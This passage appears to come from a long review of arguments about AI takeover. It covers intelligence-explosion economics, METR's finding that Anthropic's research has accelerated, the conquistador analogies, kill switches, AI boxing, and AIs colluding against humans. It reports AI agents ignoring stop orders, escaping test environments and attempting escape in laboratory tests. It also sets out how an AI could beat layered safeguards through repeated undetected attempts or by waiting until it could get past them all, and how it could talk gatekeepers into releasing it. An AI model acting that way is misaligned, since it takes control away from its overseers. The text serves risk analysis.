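Engelbart is a weak precedent for an AI, because people still had to think of every improvement to his tools, at the usual human speed. Yudkowsky's example of humans and chimpanzees supports the claim that better brains win, but it doesn't suggest that there will be only one winner. Humans overtook chimpanzees as a species whose members traded with each other and copied each other's ideas, and no single human has ever ruled all the rest.

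AI companies have also copied each other a lot. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT on it within a year. So far, that looks more like Hanson's picture. But Yudkowsky's prediction is about what happens once AIs do the research themselves, which has only begun.

### When each improvement helps to find the next

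In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Such an explosion might not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago rackets court in 1942. The reaction would die away if each neutron led to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grow if it led to more than one. Fermi let the number rise to 1.0006, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later. Output doubled that slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately,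 had reached 1.0006 on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew at what point the reaction would become dangerous because he understood uranium, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands thinking machines that well.

He tentatively attributes to Hanson the view that the return on improving AI will stay only slightly above one. In that case, the world economy as a whole would do most of the improving, and no single AI would matter much.

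Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) turns the question into one that researchers can try to measure. It supposes that AIs have taken over all research on AI software and that the number of chips stays the same. Better software then means more researchers, because the same chips can run more copies. The outcome depends on

r = doublings of software performance for each doubling of research effort

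where research effort means all the work anyone has done so far. If r is above one, each doubling of performance takes less time than the one before. If r is below one, each takes longer.

Suppose one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three times as many papers, the two AIs need three months to write all six. The doubling after that takes eighteen papers, which four AIs need four and a half months to write. In this example r is about 0.6, and each doubling takes longer than the last even though the number of AIs keeps growing.

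If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, r is about 1.7. The two AIs write the next three papers in a month and a half, and the resulting four AIs need a little over a month for the next doubling. Each wait is a quarter shorter than the one before, so any number of doublings would fit into eight months. The waits can't keep shrinking like this forever, because there must be a limit to what software can get out of a fixed number of chips, and r must fall as the software gets close to it.

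The value of r also affects how much of an advantage a head start gives. The table compares two companies that follow the same path, except that the second starts 90 days later and learns nothing from the first. The doubling times in the first and last rows come from Forethought.

| r | Days the leader takes for each of five doublings | Total days | Rival's doublings by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 | 4 |
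| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 | 2 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 73 | 0 |

After five doublings, the leader's software is 32 times better. If r is 0.7, the rival is only one doubling behind at that point and still catching up. If r is 3, the leader completes all five doublings before the rival starts.

Past research gives some idea of r. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess, the best-known example of superhuman AI, the estimate is 0.8, so r may be below the threshold of 1 needed for progress to accelerate. Forethought puts r for AI software in general at roughly 1 to 4, then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 because past improvements came while researchers' computing power was also growing. The lower range includes values on both sides of 1, so progress could either accelerate or slow down.

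### Nine hundred times as much thought

AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training a model, which takes computing power as well as cleverness. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined a company where 30 copies of an AI had replaced each member of staff, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company could then apply 900 times as much thought to research, but its computing power for experiments would grow only as fast as before.

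The five researchers guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster. Most of them said the main limit was the time it takes to run experiments, and one said that experiments already had to wait for computers. Some hoped the AIs would save computing power by avoiding subtle mistakes and stopping unpromising experiments early. The AIs might also learn more from small experiments, but one researcher warned that some methods work only in large models. Training with human feedback, for example, works on GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

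The survey is thin, since it covered only five people, all of whom the interviewers already knew, and it took place in March 2024. But even by the most optimistic answer, 900 times as much thought would speed up progress only 20 times. The range matters a great deal for a company with a three-month lead, which would make six months' worth of progress in that time at twice the old speed and five years' worth at 20 times the old speed.

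A co-author of Forethought's report on software explosions answers the objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* The answer begins with a formula that economists use when two inputs, such as workers and machines, can only partly replace each other. If thought and computing power start out equally important and computing power stays fixed, then even unlimited thought can't speed up research by more than

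maximum speed-up = 2^(1/b)

where b is larger when the inputs are harder to substitute for each other. One estimate for American manufacturing makes b about 0.4, which gives a maximum of about six. Other estimates from across the economy give maximums from about 2 to about 100.

The writer finds a maximum below 10 implausible for AI research, and doubts that it is below 30. The strongest reason is that researchers need experiments rather than chips as such, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. The number of experiments close in size to the largest models has fallen over the past ten years, because those models grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This counts against the objection that only experiments of that size are useful and that their number would stay fixed. The factory estimates also come from cases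 where the ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two, and they show the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones.

One reader found a more basic problem with the formula. It predicts that an AI company with today's staff but only an abacus to compute with would do research only a few times faster if it were given all of today's chips, which is absurd. So the speedup from adding one input depends on which input is scarcer to begin with, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if today's companies had exactly the right balance.

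In principle, AIs could work through the arithmetic of an experiment in their own reasoning, though that would be very wasteful because their reasoning also runs on chips. The writer estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, within a year and without more hardware, better software achieves as much as training with 100,000 times the computing power would. The question is hard to judge, even for someone who takes the possibility seriously. More hardware would make an intelligence explosion more likely, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no reason to assume that the supply of chips will stop growing.

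### Double speed at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

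METR is confident that growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI's help accounts for about 80 per cent of it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it also understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training by itself.

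The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump between two periods of ordinary progress. The models Anthropic hadn't released make that explanation hard to believe.

Doubling the pace of AI progress may require researchers to become much more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from such a doubling. Capabilities depend on both training compute and software, so if software is responsible for the doubling, it must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, software speeds up only by the square root of the increase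 in labour productivity, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Researchers have also used up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, compares this to a company whose researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. She writes that if the acceleration causes further acceleration, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

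Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. METR ruled out computing power for *training* as the cause, but a company whose researchers become more productive also has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their *experiments*. In the model he uses,

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

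Doubling progress through labour alone requires labour to become about 3.5 times as productive. If research computing also doubles, labour only has to become twice as productive. After allowing for such growth in computing, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

This disagreement affects how easily rivals could keep up. If much of the speed comes from computing power, a rival with enough money can buy some too. If it comes mainly from having the best AI to do the research, the company with the best model improves fastest, and its lead tends to grow.

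### One leader or several?

METR studied only Anthropic, so its assessment alone can't show that the company is pulling away from the others. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration falls from about 2 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The drop could mean that the others have sped up less, which would point towards a single leader. It could also mean that Anthropic spent part of the year catching up with models that were ahead of its own, which would fit several companies staying close together.

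Current revenue growth favours a single leader. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold. If both rates continued, Anthropic's revenue would roughly triple relative to OpenAI's every year, giving it more money to spend on chips. But tenfold growth is very hard to sustain, Google can pay for AI out of its other businesses, and customers' spending is an indirect measure of how capable a model is.

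Comparing the models that companies sell could also give a wrong estimate of one AI's lead. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have more powerful models than the ones they release and can run them with vastly more computing power. If an AI improves itself inside a company, its lead depends on how it compares with other companies' unreleased models. Two companies with equally good products might have unreleased models that are months apart.

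Anthropic's redactions are relevant to Hanson's idea that leaks keep competitors close. The company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could "accelerate other AI developers". If so, Anthropic has knowledge that its rivals lack but could use, and one departing employee could pass it to them. But companies now guard the kind of knowledge that Google published in 2017, so ideas may spread more slowly than they used to.

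METR's finding of faster progress also makes any given lead more valuable, whoever holds it. Lee expects rivals to need a few months to match the first superhuman AI, but that estimate is less reassuring when more research can be done in those months.

These figures all describe companies, and a company's lead consists partly of its data centres and staff. An AI that turned against its company would have to keep control of the data centres, or find other computers, before it could use the lead for itself.

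### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

An AI might not need an enormous lead. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that groups of people have repeatedly used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate others, and that such advantages can compound very quickly. They give the Spanish conquistadors as their example.

In an essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo discusses three such cases. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1507 and 1515. Kokotajlo warns that he isn't a historian and that the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

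Historians credit disease and local allies with much of Spain's success in conquering the Americas. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), puts both ahead of the Spaniards' steel swords. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men. The survivors found shelter in Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs. Smallpox reached the capital that autumn and killed a large part of its population, including the new emperor. Cortés returned with tens of thousands of local allies, who greatly outnumbered the Spaniards in the army that took the city. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war when Pizarro arrived.

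Smallpox helped the Spaniards through luck rather than intelligence. An AI might create a disease deliberately, but it would already need advanced biology to do so. Cortés's allies are better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares. He started with few resources and found most of his army after he arrived, by exploiting quarrels he learned about on the spot. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to help him defeat an old enemy, and they couldn't have known what Spanish rule would bring. People who helped an AI against a rival company or country might make the same mistake.

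Afonso relied on ships and cannon and on attacking places that mattered for trade. Disease doesn't explain his victories, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries. He took ports but not empires, because the Portuguese advantage was at sea and gave them little power over the interior of India.

These three successes also come from a long list of expeditions. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697, almost two centuries after Cortés landed. Someone who knew only that Spain had better weapons in 1519 could not have predicted which of these outcomes to expect. A small advantage can be enough to conquer a continent, but the three successes don't show that it usually is, or that the conquest is quick.

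Spain, Portugal, France, Britain and the Netherlands had similar technology and often fought each other while colonizing the Americas, and none of them had a decisive strategic advantage over the rest. The peoples of the Americas still lost most of their land. By the same reasoning, humanity could lose to several evenly matched AIs, unless some of them sided with humanity.

Rivalry between the Europeans did sometimes help Native Americans. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, kept much of their independence for decades by playing the French and the British against each other. Their position became much weaker after 1763, when France gave up Canada and left them with only one European power to deal with.

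## Could people stop it by switching it off or by using other AIs?

Stockfish can't stop someone from turning off its computer, and many people first assume that someone could turn off a dangerous AI too. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers that a smart AI would escape before anyone knew there was a problem. This assumes that the AI can hide its goals and has other computers to run on. It also assumes that the people who could switch it off will be slow to notice the problem or will disagree about whether to do so.

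Turning off today's AIs is easy when they run on a single machine. Fortune (2026) reports on an AI agent that ignored its user's orders to stop until the user halted it by hand. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), a company can turn off individual servers, but no single button shuts down the strongest systems, because they run across many computers. In September 2026, AI companies were already building ways to stop their systems in an emergency, though researchers didn't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

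*How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) reports that companies already run models in several data centres. A company can still switch off a model by closing all of its own data centres, unless a copy is running on someone else's computers, where the company can't turn it off and may not know about it. The largest models need racks of specialised chips, so a copy of one would need space in a data centre and couldn't run on a home computer. Renting or stealing that space leaves traces, such as bills and unexplained power use.

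It is hard to judge how well an AI could hide its aims. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), a podcast with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, Soares says that AIs in laboratory tests have already made what look like attempts to escape, though they may have been playing a role. Researchers know only about the attempts they caught. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. Those agents were detected, but the test environments had failed to contain them.

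Somebody also has to decide to use the switch. Bateman suggests treating an escaped AI like a drug cartel or a terrorist group, which governments can watch and attack. Soares accepts that people might recover from some early losses of control, but he thinks the escape of a sufficiently capable AI would be permanent, and he doesn't expect people to be ready for it. About ten years ago, people assured him that nobody would let an AI onto the internet, and then companies connected their AIs as soon as they could.

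That is good evidence about how careful companies are before anything has gone badly wrong, but weaker evidence about what governments would do after an AI had openly attacked someone. The supplement says that "maybe" there will be such warnings, and that people must prepare now if they want to use them. In evidence to the Canadian Parliament, published on openparliament.ca, MIRI's Malo Bourgon says countries would have to build an off switch, meaning the technical, institutional and legal means to agree to stop advancing AI and to check that everyone had stopped.

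If copies of the AI had already spread, the remaining options would be drastic. *How to kill a rogue AI* describes a RAND analysis of three: releasing another AI to hunt the first one down, shutting down parts of the internet, and setting off nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. As long as the AI depended on power stations run by people, they could also cut the power everywhere. But people need electricity for water, food and hospitals, so the AI could expect them to hesitate.

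Kraus replies that better security might stop an AI at any of the obstacles Sable gets past. Several imperfect safeguards can be very effective together. If an AI has to get past five independent safeguards and each stops it half the time, an attempt will succeed only about 3 per cent of the time. But if the AI can make fifty attempts without anyone noticing the failures, it has about an 80 per cent chance of getting through at least once. So it matters a great deal whether a safeguard raises an alarm when it stops something, and whether anybody then turns the AI off. Kraus's reply is strongest against an AI that sometimes fails. A patient superintelligence might wait until it could get past all five safeguards on its first attempt.

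### Alice and the concrete

Developers could also try to keep the AI where it can't reach anything. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say this is easy if nobody wants to use the AI, since developers could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never go near them. But companies build AIs to affect the world. Suppose an AI may talk only to one person, Alice, who builds the inventions it describes. Alice will have to do many things she doesn't understand, so the AI will in effect be acting through her.

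This argument doesn't require the AI to trick Alice, though Yudkowsky and Soares think a smart enough AI probably could. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* describes an experiment from 2002 in which Yudkowsky played an AI in an online chat and tried to talk human gatekeepers into letting it out. The gatekeepers knew the AI was supposed to be dangerous, and Yudkowsky had two hours and nothing valuable to offer them. At least two of them let the AI out. The chats were private, so nobody else can judge what persuaded them. One gatekeeper had bet only $20 and therefore had little incentive to hold out.

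Yudkowsky and Soares go too far when they say that an AI stops being safe once people can use it. For example, an AI can write a mathematical proof in Lean and other programs can check every step, so mathematicians can rely on the proof even if they don't trust the AI. But most of what an AI produces can't be checked this thoroughly. Soares points out that a cure for cancer might have other effects that the AI intended and that people would struggle to detect.

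Companies also want AIs that read email, run programs and use the internet. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a company that confined its AI too tightly would lose out to a more reckless one. Laws that applied to all companies could change that competitive pressure.

### Running your own copy

A chess player who doesn't want to lose to an engine can run a copy of it and play the moves it recommends. Lee says in his Understanding AI review that this gives the player about a 50/50 chance of winning. Most games between equal engines are draws, but the player's expected score is still a half. Lee concludes that the contest to worry about is between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best AI.

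The adviser doesn't have to be quite as good as the opponent. By Elo's formula, a player 100 points behind has an expected score of 0.36, though one 400 points behind has only 0.09. People would also start with far more money, factories and soldiers than a rogue AI. In the odds games, the engine could make up for its missing pieces because its human opponents made mistakes. If it gave a rook to an engine almost as good as itself, it would almost certainly lose. So Lee's objection about advisers makes his objection about resources much stronger.

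But a copy of an AI with its own goals might not help you, whereas a copy of a chess engine plays equally hard for White or Black. Lee answers that people can change how today's AIs behave by prompting them (giving them written instructions) or fine-tuning them (training them further). He thinks people will probably still be able to do this with future AIs, so if one copy went rogue, they could make others that were willing to help.

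Kraus says Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to steer any of these AIs well enough to keep them on humanity's side, and that the AIs might instead cooperate with each other and leave people out.

This reply depends on the book's earlier claim that nobody knows how to align AIs. The argument about who would win starts from one misaligned superintelligence, but the reply also assumes that every AI capable of helping is unreliable. That assumption is reasonable if alignment fails nearly every time, since rival companies train their AIs in similar ways. But someone who thinks alignment usually works would expect one rogue AI to face many loyal ones. Chapter 6 can't persuade that person without the chapters on alignment.

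*The Polarity Problem* gives an example in which each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned. If there are 20 AIs and their chances are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one is aligned. But on average only two of the 20 would be aligned, and those two might not be able to protect people from the other 18. If every company's training method had the same fault, the chances would not be independent, and 20 AIs might be no safer than one.

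Kraus thinks alignment may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares believe and might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. This seems right, because an AI that didn't share all of humanity's values could still be useful if it refused to join a plot or reported one.

People would still have to decide whether to follow an adviser's recommendations. Someone who copies an engine's moves without understanding them is in the same position as Alice. Some advice is easy to check. If an AI reports a flaw in a program, an engineer can look for it. The design of a new weapon would be much harder to check.

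A fast AI adviser is also less useful to people who decide slowly. A government could let its AI respond to attacks without waiting for approval, but it would then have less control if the AI turned out to be untrustworthy.

### A treaty without the allies

Rival AIs might make a deal at humanity's expense. Britain and France did something similar when they made peace in 1763, redrawing the map of much of North America without including any Native nation in the negotiations, even those that had fought as their allies.

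Some people hope to prevent an AI takeover by playing AIs off against each other. They reason that AIs whose goals conflict with ours probably have goals that conflict with each other's too, so people could put them in situations where each gains by betraying the rest. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes this reasoning but argues that the AIs would still ally against humans.

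Such an alliance might fail. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* illustrates this with a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two people would rather go to either concert together than go alone, but one prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky. If both hold out for their favourite, they each end up alone. Two AIs could likewise stand to gain from removing humanity and still fail to agree on how to divide the world afterwards. That might not help people much, since a war between the AIs could be just as dangerous to people as an alliance.

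*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* examines what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for completely selfish AIs. One possibility is to reward informers. If 200 AIs know about a plot and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that they all stay silent is only 13 per cent. But if they are copies of the same model, they may all make the same choice, and the chance of silence could be close to 99 per cent. Informers are therefore more useful if they come from different developers and can't discuss the plot in private.

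People would have something to offer at first, because they would control the electricity, the chip factories and the law. The second-best AI might also fear the best one, which would no longer need its help after defeating humanity. Both advantages would shrink as AIs took over more of the economy.

Even a lasting balance of power among AIs might not protect people. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) considers a world in which many AIs compete and cooperate fairly stably, perhaps while copying themselves in enormous numbers. No single AI could take everything, but together they might still use up the land and energy that people need.

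### Finding flaws and fixing them

Even with loyal AIs nearly as good as the rogue one, people could lose if attacking is much easier than defending.

Software security gives some recent evidence. In 2026 AI found flaws in programs faster than people fixed them, but attackers seem to exploit only a small share of recorded flaws.

Even if that share stays small, the number of exploited flaws can grow as AI finds more of them. Today's attackers don't need to use every flaw they know about, but an AI with thousands of copies might exploit a much larger share. However, attackers can't use a flaw once everyone has installed the fix, and companies can have an AI search their programs for flaws before releasing them. AI might therefore make software safer in the long run but more dangerous while many known flaws remain unfixed.

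Defence looks harder in biology, because a disease spreads by itself but people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorise it until December. Most of that time went on testing the vaccine and preparing to manufacture it, so a cleverer adviser would have saved very little of it. A misaligned AI could skip safety tests, but anyone trying to protect people would want to run at least some.

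If attacking is easier than defending, though, the AI would be vulnerable too. Data centres are large, stay in one place and need a lot of power, so they would be hard to protect from an army that knew where they were. The AI would have to stay hidden or spread out until it could defend itself.

### Cyborg horses

People might also try to keep up by making themselves smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares support research on this, but in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* they argue that AI would pull ahead before enhanced humans could match it. They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible, but engineers would have built the racing car first.

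Yudkowsky and Soares are especially doubtful about brain implants. Screens already send information into the brain, and people take in written words quickly. To do much better, an implant would have to load skills or experience directly, and as far as they know, scientists are a long way from understanding how the brain stores them. If scientists made progress on this, AI researchers might be able to use it before anyone had finished a working implant. Implants already let some paralysed people type and use a mouse, but for everyone else a keyboard is hard to improve on. Even if a person could control ten computers by thought, an AI might control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

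The comparison with horses doesn't prove anything by itself, but Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that superintelligent AI will arrive before human enhancement. AI is improving every few months, while no implant yet makes a healthy person more intelligent. Genetic enhancement would be slow even if it worked, because the children would need about twenty years to grow up.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that smarter researchers might find a solution to alignment and be able to recognise that it works. *Why would making humans smarter help?* says that alignment doesn't look fundamentally unsolvable, but that people aren't yet intelligent enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that it works. Smarter researchers would have to find the solution before anyone built a superintelligence, which is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares want AI research to stop in the meantime.
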